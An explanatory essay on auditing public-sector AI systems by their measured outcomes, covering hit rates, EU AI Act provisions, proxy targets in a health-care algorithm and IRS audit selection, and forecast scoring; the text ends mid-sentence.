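# Auditing AI systems by their measured outcomes: which public-sector tasks allow it

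## What it means to audit an AI system by its outcomes

An outcome audit of an AI system compares the system's effects with what its builders or operators say it is for. AI auditors more often examine the code, the training data, the accompanying documents or the procedures of the office that uses the system. Public bodies now use AI to flag suspicious claims, read medical scans, answer letters from citizens and draft documents. For some of these tasks, an auditor can find out fairly directly whether the system does its job. For others this is very hard, usually because of the task itself rather than the auditor's skill.

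A benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month might use a model to score each one, flag the 1,000 with the highest scores, and have officials check those before paying. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions runs a model of roughly this kind on requests for benefit advances. The score and the flag are the system's *output*. The *outcome* is what happens next, such as the office stopping a false claim or an honest claimant waiting three weeks for rent money. To judge whether a flag was right, the office also needs the *ground truth*, a record of whether the claim was false. The official's finding after the check usually has to serve as that record.

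Now suppose that somebody knew the truth about all 10,000 claims. The numbers are invented.

| | False claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all claims that are false: 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The *hit rate* is the share of flagged claims that turn out to be false, 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The *miss rate* is the share of false claims that the model fails to flag, 200 out of 500, or 40%. (Statisticians call the hit rate "precision". Some writers use "hit rate" for the share of false claims caught, which is 60% in this example, so it pays to check which one a vendor has in mind.)

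A hit rate of 30% means that seven in ten of the people whose payments the office held up had done nothing wrong. Even so, officials find 300 false claims by checking the 1,000 that the model flags, compared with about 50 if they picked 1,000 at random. Overall accuracy is a worse guide than either the hit rate or this comparison, because the model classifies 9,100 of 10,000 claims correctly, while a model that never flagged anybody would classify 9,500 correctly.

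The hit rate also depends on where the office uses the model. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the share of honest claims that the model flags (700 out of 9,500, about 7.4%). Then

hit rate = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

With *b* at 5%, this gives the 30% in the table. If the same model is used for a benefit where only 1% of claims are false, and *m* and *f* stay the same, the hit rate drops below 8%, even though the model is just as good at telling false claims from honest ones. Auditors can therefore learn little about one office from another's hit rate unless they know both base rates.

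A real benefits office has a bigger problem because it sees only the top row. Officials never opened the other 9,000 claims, so they can't tell the 200 from the 8,800. The office can work out its hit rate, but not its miss rate or the base rate.

Even the full table would not show whether the model achieved its purpose. Suppose the ministry bought it to reduce the money lost to false claims. The 300 correct flags save money only if officials act on them and the office would otherwise have paid those claims. If the old manual checks would have caught 250 of the 300, the model has added only 50, and that gain has to be weighed against the delays to the 700 honest claimants.

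### What other audits can see

An auditor can read the code to find out whether a claimant's nationality goes into the score. The documentation can show how the developers tested the model, and sometimes that they tested it badly. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom's summary for public auditors from Norway's audit office, gives the standard example of developers who test a model on the same data they used to train it. They will get good test results, but the model will do worse on new cases. An auditor who spends a day in the office can see that officials have two minutes per claim and agree with nearly every flag.

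An advantage of reviewing a system's code and documents is that auditors can do it before the system affects anyone, whereas an outcome audit has to wait until there are outcomes to measure.

These inspections cannot establish that the system works. A model can have tidy code, complete documents and a human signature on each decision, and still flag claims no more accurately than random selection would. An outcome auditor would notice this by comparing the flags with the findings. She would also need much less from the vendor, because the comparison doesn't require the source code, which vendors often refuse to show.

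Inspection is still needed. A model could reach a respectable hit rate of 30% by an indefensible method, such as marking down foreign surnames. Britain's National Audit Office, in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, warns that developers often concentrate on particular numerical measures of performance and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. An auditor who asked for only one outcome figure would make the same mistake. Some of what she would miss can also be measured as an outcome. She could draw up the table separately for different groups of claimants and see whose honest claims the model flags most.

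### Intended purpose in European law

The comparison needs a statement of the system's purpose, and the European Union's AI Act specifies where an auditor can find one. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, point 12 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider means it to have, in a particular setting and under particular conditions. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so a ministry that builds its own model is also a provider. The auditor can find the intended purpose in the provider's instructions for use, technical documentation, and promotional material and statements. Promotional material is useful because a company that told a ministry its software would find fraudsters will have trouble arguing later that the software was only meant to produce a score, even if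 the manual describes it that way.

Point 18 of the same article defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Together, the two definitions come close to defining an outcome audit in law, but the Act treats purpose as a use, and a system can fulfil its use without doing any good. The invented model fulfils its use every month by ranking claims by risk so that officials can check the riskiest, even if this has no effect on how much money goes to false claims. An outcome audit has to cover both use and effect. The intended effect may be recorded only by the deployer, the body that uses the system, in a business case or budget request that the provider never saw.

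Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. Deployers may supply the data. This duty is much weaker than a continuous outcome audit, because providers monitor their own systems and do so to judge whether they still meet the Act's requirements, which cover things like data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It does not require anyone to show that a system improved outcomes, for example by reducing fraud. The duty also excludes the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement bodies, and outcomes in police work are already hard to observe.

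The monitoring duty in Article 72 has no practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the core rules on high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Article 72 itself was not postponed, but the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) explained to member states, while the change was still a proposal, that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the Act's other duties for high-risk systems do not bind anyone before then.

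Providers should get official guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of those dates. If a benefits model is already in service by then, its provider and the public authority that uses it have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly.

### Work that a manager can see, and results that she can see

The question of when anybody can measure outcomes in government is much older than AI. The political scientist James Q. Wilson took it up in *Bureaucracy* (1989), where he asked two things about an agency: can its managers watch the staff do their work, and can they see what comes of it? (Wilson's own word for the work is "outputs", which invites confusion with a model's output.)

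Wilson calls an agency a *production* agency if managers can see both the work and its results. In an agency that pays retirement pensions, for example, a supervisor can follow each step of a clerk's work and check whether the right sum reached the right person. An army in peacetime is a *procedural* agency, because inspectors can look over every drill and vehicle but nobody knows whether any of it would win a war. At war, the same army becomes a *craft* agency, because headquarters can't see what its units do from hour to hour but soon learns which side holds the town. Schools and police patrols are *coping* agencies, where managers can see neither the work nor its results. A head teacher, for example, is rarely in the classroom, and what a pupil becomes at thirty has many causes besides the lessons.

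The types fit individual tasks better than whole agencies. davekasten, a policy consultant who reviewed the book on the forum LessWrong, retells Wilson's story of the US Social Security Administration, which was efficient and had happy staff while it sent pensions to the old. Congress then gave it disability benefits as well. Staff now had to decide, often against the claimant's wishes, who was truly disabled, and the agency missed its deadlines while morale collapsed. An auditor can check a claimant's age against records, but may have only a second judgment to check a decision about whether a bad back keeps someone from working.

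An opaque model is one whose reasoning nobody can inspect, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. An auditor cannot follow how the model got from a claim to a score, but she may be able to see what happened to the claim and judge the model by that, much as she would judge Wilson's craft worker.

The comparison between an opaque model and a craft worker has limits. A model is easier to supervise than a soldier in that the office can keep a log of every score it gives. But Wilson's craft agencies relied on training and a sense of duty to keep people honest when nobody was watching, and a manager has less reason to rely on anything similar in a model. The most important limit is that a craft worker's outcomes are visible even though the work is hidden, whereas an opaque model's outcomes are visible only if the task makes them so. On a coping task, the auditor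 can see neither the model's reasoning nor its results.

In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) argues that the outcomes of coping tasks, such as policing, can sometimes be measured on a small scale. A rise or fall in a city's robberies may not be due to the police. The usual substitutes, such as response times and arrest rates, describe what the police do and may have no relation to how safe people are. He proposes choosing one neighbourhood and one problem, such as a bar with constant brawls, and measuring conditions before and after the police act. He suggests counting calls for help from that address, paying a resident to count drug dealers on the street at set times, and telephoning a random sample of residents.

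The same approach often works for AI, sometimes with less effort, because a model inside a coping agency may do one narrow job. For example, a clerk can check whether a police force's camera software read a number plate correctly by looking at the photograph, even though no single figure can show whether the force as a whole succeeds.

Wilson also describes workplace safety inspectors who wrote up minor but clear-cut breaches, which were easy to record, and gave less attention to health hazards, which were more serious but harder to measure. Narrowing an audit to reward what is easy to record will push an agency the same way.

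### Rules on results and rules on management

What regulators demand of a firm depends on what they can check. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which the state intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes an action, such as fitting a particular filter. A performance-based rule sets a required result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets the firm choose how to meet it. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for dealing with them.

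One of the cases Coglianese and Lazer discuss is meat inspection. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which finds filth and rot but is poor at finding bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that made each plant list the hazards in its process, find the points where it could control them, set a limit for each point, check that limit at regular intervals and correct any lapse. Inspectors could then review the plan and records and take their own samples. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that such rules can be effective where firms differ greatly from one another and regulators find the results relatively hard to monitor.

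Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, notes that there is little evidence on how well performance rules work, though nearly everybody praises them. They can work badly and create new problems when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. For example, carmakers sold diesel engines that ran cleanly only during the official test.

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argued that AI tools are too varied, and change too quickly, for uniform design standards or uniform performance tests. They proposed that regulators instead make firms manage their own risks, with human oversight throughout. This seems right for AI in general, but a footnote in the article matters more for the auditor of one particular system. There they write that performance tests still make sense where a tool does a narrow, well-defined task. For example,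 an AI-assisted brake can face the same test as any other brake. They expect more difficulty with generative models, because people use them for many different purposes.

Article 72 of the AI Act is mostly a management rule in this sense. It requires providers to have a monitoring plan but doesn't specify, for example, how many false claims a benefits model must catch. A public body that wants a numerical target can write one into the contract if the task is narrow enough to have one.

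### Five conditions

The benefits office and the two theories between them suggest what an outcome audit needs:

- A measurable purpose: someone has said what the system is for in terms that a count could settle.
- A record of what happened: each case has a ground truth that the auditor can trust.
- Outcomes for cases not selected: somebody knows something about the 9,000 claims that no official opened.
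- A comparison: the auditor can estimate how the same cases would have gone without the system.
- Enough cases: there are so many of them, and they are so recent, that neither luck nor a change in circumstances explains the result.

If a task meets only some of these conditions, the audit supports a smaller claim. With the first two alone, an auditor can report how often the flags were right. She needs the third to say how much fraud the model missed, and the fourth to say whether the model made any difference.

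### How often governments check

Available counts suggest that governments rarely audit AI systems by their outcomes. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 36 member countries, excluding Germany and the United States, that covers 2023 and 2024. Governments in 35 of the 36 use AI, but only 10 report having measured the impact, financial or otherwise, of any AI use. Even that number overstates how many have measured outcomes, because the survey also counts forecasts made before launch. Four countries have measured the impact across a whole sector of government. Audits after deployment take place in 11 countries, though such an audit may be a check of documents. Half of the countries say that evidence of potential savings guides their decisions to adopt AI, but the OECD questions what that evidence can be.

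Before measuring outcomes, an auditor needs a list of systems to choose from, but only three of the 36 countries (Australia, Canada and Estonia) require their agencies to report AI uses to a central repository. Another ten have a voluntary repository. The Dutch public register, which has more than 1,300 algorithms, is an exception because each entry gives the algorithm's purpose.

The figures that governments put forward often measure output rather than outcomes. One of the OECD's showcase examples is Alice, a Brazilian system that scans public purchasing for signs of fraud, error and waste. In 2023 Alice scanned nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, on contracts worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion. Calculating a hit rate would require the number of those audits that found a problem, but the OECD gives the value of the contracts instead. It also reports that the time to process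 an audit fell from 400 days to 8, which is an outcome figure if the purpose was speed. Iceland's government chatbot, another of the examples, handles 90% of citizens' correspondence, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them got a correct answer.

National audit offices have found the same gap at the planning stage. In March 2024 the National Audit Office, in *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*, found that the British government's draft strategy for AI in public services did not yet have an implementation plan with performance metrics. Later audits are much easier if the criteria for success are written down at the start. Two years later, the question was still largely one of readiness. SAI Israel (2026), the Israeli state audit office, coordinated a joint audit by twelve members of EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices, on how well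 prepared governments are to introduce AI. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports the institute's finding that there is also little evidence on whether measures to govern AI achieve their aims.

The nearest thing to a common method is a catalogue for auditors. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published the first version in 2020 (AI Standards Hub, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, 2020). Brazil's audit office has worked with them on the current version. According to the National Audit Office, the catalogue has checklists for six areas: governance and accountability, data quality and management, model development, evaluation before deployment, control of changes, and monitoring in live operation. A separate helper tool lists the controls that auditors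 should expect to find and makes evidence easier to collect.

Most of that is inspection of documents and procedures. Outcomes can come in under the last heading, once the system is running, though a public body could presumably satisfy it by having a monitoring process, without anyone asking what the process had found. Beckstrom's summary of the earlier version suggests that auditors begin by asking whether the agency has a clear goal for the system, a question that takes no knowledge of machine learning. Without a goal, the people who monitor the live system can collect figures but can't judge whether the system is achieving what it should.

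## Turning an intended purpose into something that can be measured

Suppose a ministry buys a model "to reduce the money lost to false claims". To measure whether the model achieves this aim, an auditor first needs a quantity that stands for it, such as the money that the office would once have paid on false claims and now keeps. She then needs a variable that somebody records, perhaps the amount that officials enter in the case file when they refuse or reduce a claim after a check. Finally, she and the ministry need to agree on a threshold, the value at which they will call the model a success.

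Something can get lost at each step. The sums in the case files include cuts that claimants later reverse on appeal, and they leave out people who never send in a false claim because they have heard about the checks. The threshold looks like a technicality, but it contains a judgment about what an honest claimant's time is worth. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a check costs the office £60 and saves £400 whenever the claim turns out to be false. Checks then pay for themselves at any hit rate above 60/400, or 15%. If the ministry also puts a price *d* on the delay to each honest claimant, the break-even hit rate *h* solves

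400*h* = 60 + *d*(1 − *h*)

The minimum hit rate is about 21% if *d* is £30 and about 38% if *d* is £150. The hypothetical benefits model has a hit rate of 30%, so it passes only at the lower price.

Developers who skip this calculation need another basis for their threshold. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a paper on the hiring software HireVue that used a common measure called AUC. AUC is the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen good candidate above a randomly chosen bad one, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The cited paper described any score above 0.60 as telling candidates apart "fairly well", but gave no evidence for that cut-off.

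### Construct validity

Social scientists call something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care, a *construct*. To measure it, they have to infer it from what they can observe, and their method for doing so is its *operationalisation*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the resulting number measures what its users say it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argued that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation, which developers tend to treat as the same thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, found that evaluators of AI still paid limited attention to construct validity.

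The simplest example in Jacobs and Wallach's paper is a person's height. Write the *n*th measurement as

*ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*

where *h* is the true height and *εₙ* the error. If the errors are random, the average of many measurements approaches *h*. But suppose the heights come from dating websites, where both sexes exaggerate and men do so more often and by more. The average difference between men and women will then be too large, and collecting more profiles won't help. The same goes for an auditor's proxies. She can live with careless typing in 10,000 case files if the mistakes go both ways, but not with an error that leans one way for one group of claimants.

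A measure should also be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result twice if nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a model of teacher effectiveness that scored a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Their other example is Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. The system added up the wages that arrived in a one-month window, so a claimant who got £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could seem to have earned £2,000 in a month, and lose benefit as a result. The developers could have caught this by moving the start of the window and checking whether the claimant's calculated income changed.

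For validity itself, Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects:

| Aspect | What an auditor would ask |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the figures look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct, and only that? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same thing? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? |
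| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what researchers already believe about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? |

Validity is a matter of degree, and an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from the answers to some of these questions. For example, a score for a defendant's risk of committing another crime is usually based on arrest data. It will probably agree well with other scores based on arrests, but the auditor can't learn anything from that agreement about crimes that led to no arrest.

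### A health programme that predicted cost

The best-known case of a wrong target involves software that American health systems used to choose patients with complicated illnesses for programmes offering dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this software. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

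Unlike most outsiders, the researchers had the software's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted, and records of what later happened to the patients. The inputs did not include race. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the software prompted a doctor to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th.

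At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy, because a doctor has to see a patient to diagnose an illness, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia.

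The cause was the choice of what to predict, which was each patient's cost in the following year. The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and assumed these were the patients with the greatest need. Patients with greater need usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had more trouble getting care and less reason to trust the people who gave it.

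An auditor who checked the scores against cost would have passed the software, even after breaking the results down by race, because the scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Around the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The auditor could have found the problem only by comparing the scores with a measure of health, which the developers had not used.

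Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. All three models performed reasonably well by the usual standards. In a separate simulation with the original software, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the programme's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on illnesses that the patients turned out to have, so 46.5% is a benchmark that a model could not be expected to reach.

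Human review made little difference. Black patients were 19.2% of those the programme enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Changing the target worked much better than human review. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess of illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%.

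Predicting cost made some sense, because saving money was one of the programme's purposes and insurers already had the data. But cost was a poor stand-in for need, and nobody could have discovered that by checking how accurately the software predicted cost.

### What the American tax agency counts

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can examine only a small share of tax returns and uses models to help choose them. (Such an examination is usually called an "audit" in the US.) *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), cites IRS policy that the primary objective in selecting returns is to "promote the highest degree of voluntary compliance", which means getting people to pay what they owe on time without the IRS having to pursue them.

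The agency mostly counts the *no-change rate*, the share of examinations that end without any change to the return. If a change means that the examiner found an error, this is 100% minus the hit rate. The agency also counts the additional tax it assesses, sometimes per hour of examiners' work. Both measures cover only the people it examined, but voluntary compliance depends mainly on everybody else, including the plumber who declares his cash jobs because his neighbour was examined last year. A programme could find an error in every return it examined without making other taxpayers more compliant.

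The IRS does have a figure closer to its aim. Its National Research Program examines a random sample of returns, almost line by line, to estimate how well different groups of taxpayers comply. For 2021, the agency estimated the gap between what people owed and what they paid voluntarily and on time at $688 billion, including $542 billion from underreporting. But this gap can't serve as the score of any one model, because a new tax law or a recession could change it by billions.

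TIGTA reviewed four models from three AI projects. One suggests three items on an individual's return for an examiner to check. Another, still in a pilot, selects individual returns. The other two score the returns of mid-sized companies and of very large partnerships. All four look for anomalies. The company model, for instance, estimates each line of a return from the other lines and raises the risk score when the taxpayer's figure is far from the estimate. It learns from current returns, not from the results of past examinations. This adds another proxy at the start of the chain, because an unusual return may be honest and a common kind of cheating may not look unusual.

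The inspector's main finding was that the IRS had no adequate process for evaluating whether the models in use did better than the methods they replaced, or met their objectives. Before launch, the agency had piloted the individual-return models with random samples and controls, and had tried the company model on old examination results. After launch, the division that examines large businesses had no specific data on the results of examinations that the company model had led to, although an earlier inspection had supplied a baseline by finding that nearly half of the examinations under the previous method had changed nothing. None of the 82 examinations of 2021 returns for the partnership model had closed, so there were no results.

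The model that suggests items on individual returns had freed 14 employees from sorting returns by hand, and the IRS estimated that they could bring in about $26 million a year by conducting examinations instead. That is a reasonable estimate of the value of 14 extra examiners, but only the pilot provides evidence on whether the model picks better items than those employees did.

The IRS agreed to all three of the inspector's recommendations, including a measurement plan for the models in use, but said the plan would depend on staffing and new Treasury guidance.

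### When silence counts as a hit

Even the no-change rate doesn't measure quite what its name suggests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how the IRS examines people who claim refundable tax credits. If such a credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays out the difference in cash. The largest is the Earned Income Tax Credit, for people in low-paid work. The IRS conducts these examinations by post and usually holds back the refund until they end.

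GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) found that the IRS withholds the refund and records the case as a "change" if a taxpayer never answers its audit letters or answers without enough proof. Between 2017 and 2022, roughly a quarter to a third of the audits selected by the main selection system ended because the taxpayer did not respond.

Suppose that out of 100 examinations, 60 confirm an error, 10 change nothing and 30 get no response from the taxpayer. The official no-change rate is 10%. Leaving out the 30 cases without a response makes it 10 out of 70, or 14%. If half of the taxpayers who didn't respond were entitled to the money, the true rate is 25%. The IRS told GAO that, according to past research, few such taxpayers would have been eligible for the credit, but it conceded that some probably were.

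This matters most when the agency compares two models. A model can lower the no-change rate by selecting more returns with errors or more people who don't answer letters, perhaps because they have moved or read English poorly. The IRS piloted a new scoring model for these credits and put it into use in 2024. In the pilot, it had a lower no-change rate than the old model but also selected a high share of cases that ended by default. An auditor would need to separate the errors found from the defaults before calling the new model better. The agency's research had found that Black taxpayers were more likely than others not to respond, so the choice of what to count also affects whom the agency examines.

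GAO made six recommendations, and the IRS accepted them all. The first was to calculate the no-change rate in three ways: for all cases, excluding defaults, and excluding cases where the taxpayer never replied. GAO also recommended using other performance measures, such as revenue, and checking the reliability of two outside databases on children and custody. The remaining three recommendations concerned guidance and reviews for detecting bias in planning and selection. In July 2026 GAO still listed all six as open, and its latest update from the IRS was from January 2025.

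### How the target decides who gets examined

The IRS doesn't record race, and its selection systems don't use it. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated race from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods, and checked the method against voter records that state race. Across 148 million returns for 2014, it found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the difference arose among claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, for whom the estimated audit rates were 3.00% for Black taxpayers and 1.04% for the rest.

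To find out why, the researchers needed to know which returns contained errors, including returns the agency would never have picked. They used nearly 72,000 random research examinations from 2010 to 2014. Because the examined returns were a random sample and examiners had checked them closely, the researchers could treat them as a small population whose errors were known. They ranked the credit claimants in the sample by various rules, simulated examining the top 1.45%, which was the agency's actual rate, and looked up what the examiners had found. Research examiners miss some underreporting too, but mostly among people with very high incomes. Audits of other selection systems need random control groups for the same reason.

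The researchers trained one model to predict all the tax that a claimant had underreported, and another to predict only the credits that the claimant had wrongly received:

| Result of the simulation | Target: all underreported tax | Target: overclaimed credits |
|---|---|---|
| Selected returns with underreporting | 90.2% | 89.1% |
| Average underreporting per selected return | $10,164 | $5,952 |
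| Examination rate, Black claimants | 0.45% | 2.84% |
| Examination rate, other claimants | 1.71% | 1.09% |

These models have similar hit rates, but one finds far more money, and their racial gaps run in opposite directions. An auditor who looked only at hit rates would miss both differences. The largest underreporters among credit claimants are people who hide so much business income that they appear to be poor, and relatively few of them are Black. Mistakes about which children a person may claim are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, and those mistakes mostly affect credits. Poor prediction can't fully explain the gap, because an agency that knew exactly how much tax each person had underreported and went after the largest sums would still examine Black claimants less often than others.

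The agency keeps its rules secret, so the researchers had to infer the target. Official documents describe the main selection programme as a way to find people who don't qualify for credits, and the simulated credit model produced a racial gap close to the real one. This is fairly strong evidence of how the system worked in the 2010s, but all of the study's data predate the 2024 scoring model.

Switching to total tax would be expensive. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that an examination costs about $370 for a return with substantial business income and $23 for any other return. The switch would raise the share of returns with substantial business income among those examined from 3% to 93%. Dividing the average amount found by the average cost gives very roughly $30 per dollar spent for the total-tax target and $180 for the credit target. This calculation favors the credit target, because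 a cheap examination by post would miss some of what the research examiners found. Still, an agency with a fixed budget for examiners has a reason to choose the credit target, even though it finds less money per return.

### The case against choosing a target

Wang and colleagues think this kind of problem is inherent in *predictive optimization*, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Selecting tax returns for audit is a borderline case, since any error is already on the return, but their argument about targets applies equally to it.

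"Against Predictive Optimization" argues that developers can seldom observe what they care about, so they predict something else. Courts, for example, want to know who will commit a crime but get a prediction of who will be arrested. The developer's goal may also differ from the public's, as when a police force wants speeding tickets and the public wants safer roads. Or the goal may be vague, or have too many aspects for one variable to capture, as with university admissions. In each case, accuracy in predicting the chosen variable doesn't establish accuracy on the goal. The paper examines eight systems in use and finds at least partial evidence of this problem in all of them. It would put the burden of proof on developers and stop those who can't meet it.

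The best reply, which Wang and colleagues themselves set out following a paper by Johnson and Zhang, compares models with what governments do without them. An ordinary welfare rule may begin with a loose agreement that help should go to the "deserving". Officials pick some criteria that seem relevant, an interest group gets its own category added, and nobody tests whether the rule achieves its purpose. A model at least needs an explicit target, which critics can compare with the goal. Wang and colleagues answer that governments could test ordinary rules too, which is true, but they concede that such tests are rare because they are slow and expensive.

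I think the health-cost study favours the reply from an auditor's point of view. Once the researchers knew that the software predicted cost, they could measure the gap between cost and illness, and change the target. Doing this with several hundred doctors would have been much harder, because each would have had a private idea of who needed help. But the researchers needed unusual access to learn the target, and the hospital's health records to measure the gap. Elzayn's group included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, and even they could not publish how the agency selects returns, so the public still cannot see the target.

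Wang and colleagues point out that social scientists routinely use proxies to study groups, whereas a model uses them to decide about one person. An outcome audit also studies groups, so a proxy that is too crude to justify holding back one family's refund may be good enough to show whether a model has improved on the old method, provided that the proxy's errors don't favour either method.

### Conflicting aims and unwritten ones

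TIGTA reports that in the pilot of the IRS model for selecting individual returns, the model brought in more tax per hour of examination but also had a higher no-change rate, which is worse for honest taxpayers. The agency had not decided whether to use it. More data would not settle that decision, because someone has to say how much extra revenue would justify examining one more person who has done nothing wrong. That amount is the price *d* from the benefits office example. A political aim also limited how the model could be used, since a former Treasury secretary had ordered the agency not to raise examination rates above their historical level for households with incomes below $400,000.

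When aims conflict, a single weighted score hides the choice between them in its weights. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that disputes about fairness formulas are often disputes about values. An auditor does better to report each measure separately and ask the deployer, before the results are in, which one should improve and how much the others may worsen. In the pilot, the model would have passed if the agency had required only more revenue per hour, but failed if it had also required no rise in the no-change rate.

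Some aims conflict less than they seem to. The IRS office that examines credit claims plans its work with a tool that can be set to favour revenue, a low share of audits that end without a change, speed or the share of taxpayers who respond. Its officials told GAO that different settings tend to produce similar plans. GAO concluded that the agency might be able to take demographic equity into account without giving up revenue. The agency had no guidance on considering equity, and its written definition of fairness covered compliance and taxpayers' rights, not race.

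An aim that nobody wrote down is harder to audit, but there is often evidence of it. The heavy examination of credit claimants dates from a 1997 bargain in which the Clinton administration kept the credit's funding and House Republicans got stricter enforcement. An auditor could look for such a bargain in budget papers or legislative testimony. She can also check what the developers trained the model to predict. This shows the aim they actually pursued, even if they advertised a different one, though a general chatbot may have no such target.

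If several purposes remain plausible, the auditor can report a result for each. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, the model that targets credits finds an average of $5,144 in wrongly claimed credits per return, compared with $2,174 for the model that targets all underreported tax. The credit model succeeds if the purpose is to stop improper payments of credits. If the purpose is to recover as much unpaid tax as possible from a given number of examinations, it leaves more than $4,000 per return uncollected. The choice between these purposes belongs to Congress and the Treasury.

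## Establishing what actually happened in each case

After an auditor and a ministry agree on a measure, the auditor still has to find out what was true in each case. For American tax returns, she could use the examinations of randomly selected returns that are done for research. Most public bodies have no equivalent and rely on whatever their staff write down.

A good record of outcomes is independent of the system under audit, covers every case, arrives soon after the decision, and is one that different observers would agree on. In the invented benefits office, the record is an official's finding after a check, and it is weak on all four counts. The official has seen the system's flag, which may influence the finding, and nobody checks the other 9,000 claims. An appeal may overturn the finding a year later, and a colleague reading the same file might decide that the claimant misread the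 form rather than lied.

### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting comes closest to having all four qualities. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which national governments fund, has long used a physical model, the IFS, that predicts the weather by solving the equations that describe the atmosphere. Since 2025 it has also run the AIFS, an AI model trained on decades of past weather. Both forecast up to 15 days ahead, so the record of what happened is complete about two weeks after each forecast. Thousands of stations take measurements regardless of what the models predicted, and two people reading the same thermometer will write down the same number.

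The usual score for a single forecast is the root mean square error. For *n* forecasts *fᵢ* and the matching observations *oᵢ*,

RMSE = √[ (1/*n*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)² ]

If three temperature forecasts are wrong by 1, 1 and 4 degrees, the average error is 2 degrees, but the root mean square error (RMSE) is about 2.4 because squaring gives the largest error more weight. For most variables, ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* mandates a version of RMSE in which each point has its own weight.

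The RMSE also favours cautious forecasts. Suppose a storm will pass either north or south of a town and nobody can tell which. Forecasting moderate wind on both sides will usually give a better RMSE than picking one path, even though neither side will get moderate wind. Early AI models were trained to minimise squared errors, and Lang and Magnusson (2025) note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that these models tended to produce overly smooth weather maps.

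Forecasters therefore also run a model many times with small variations, which gives a spread of possible outcomes called an ensemble. To score an ensemble they use the continuous ranked probability score. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, define it as

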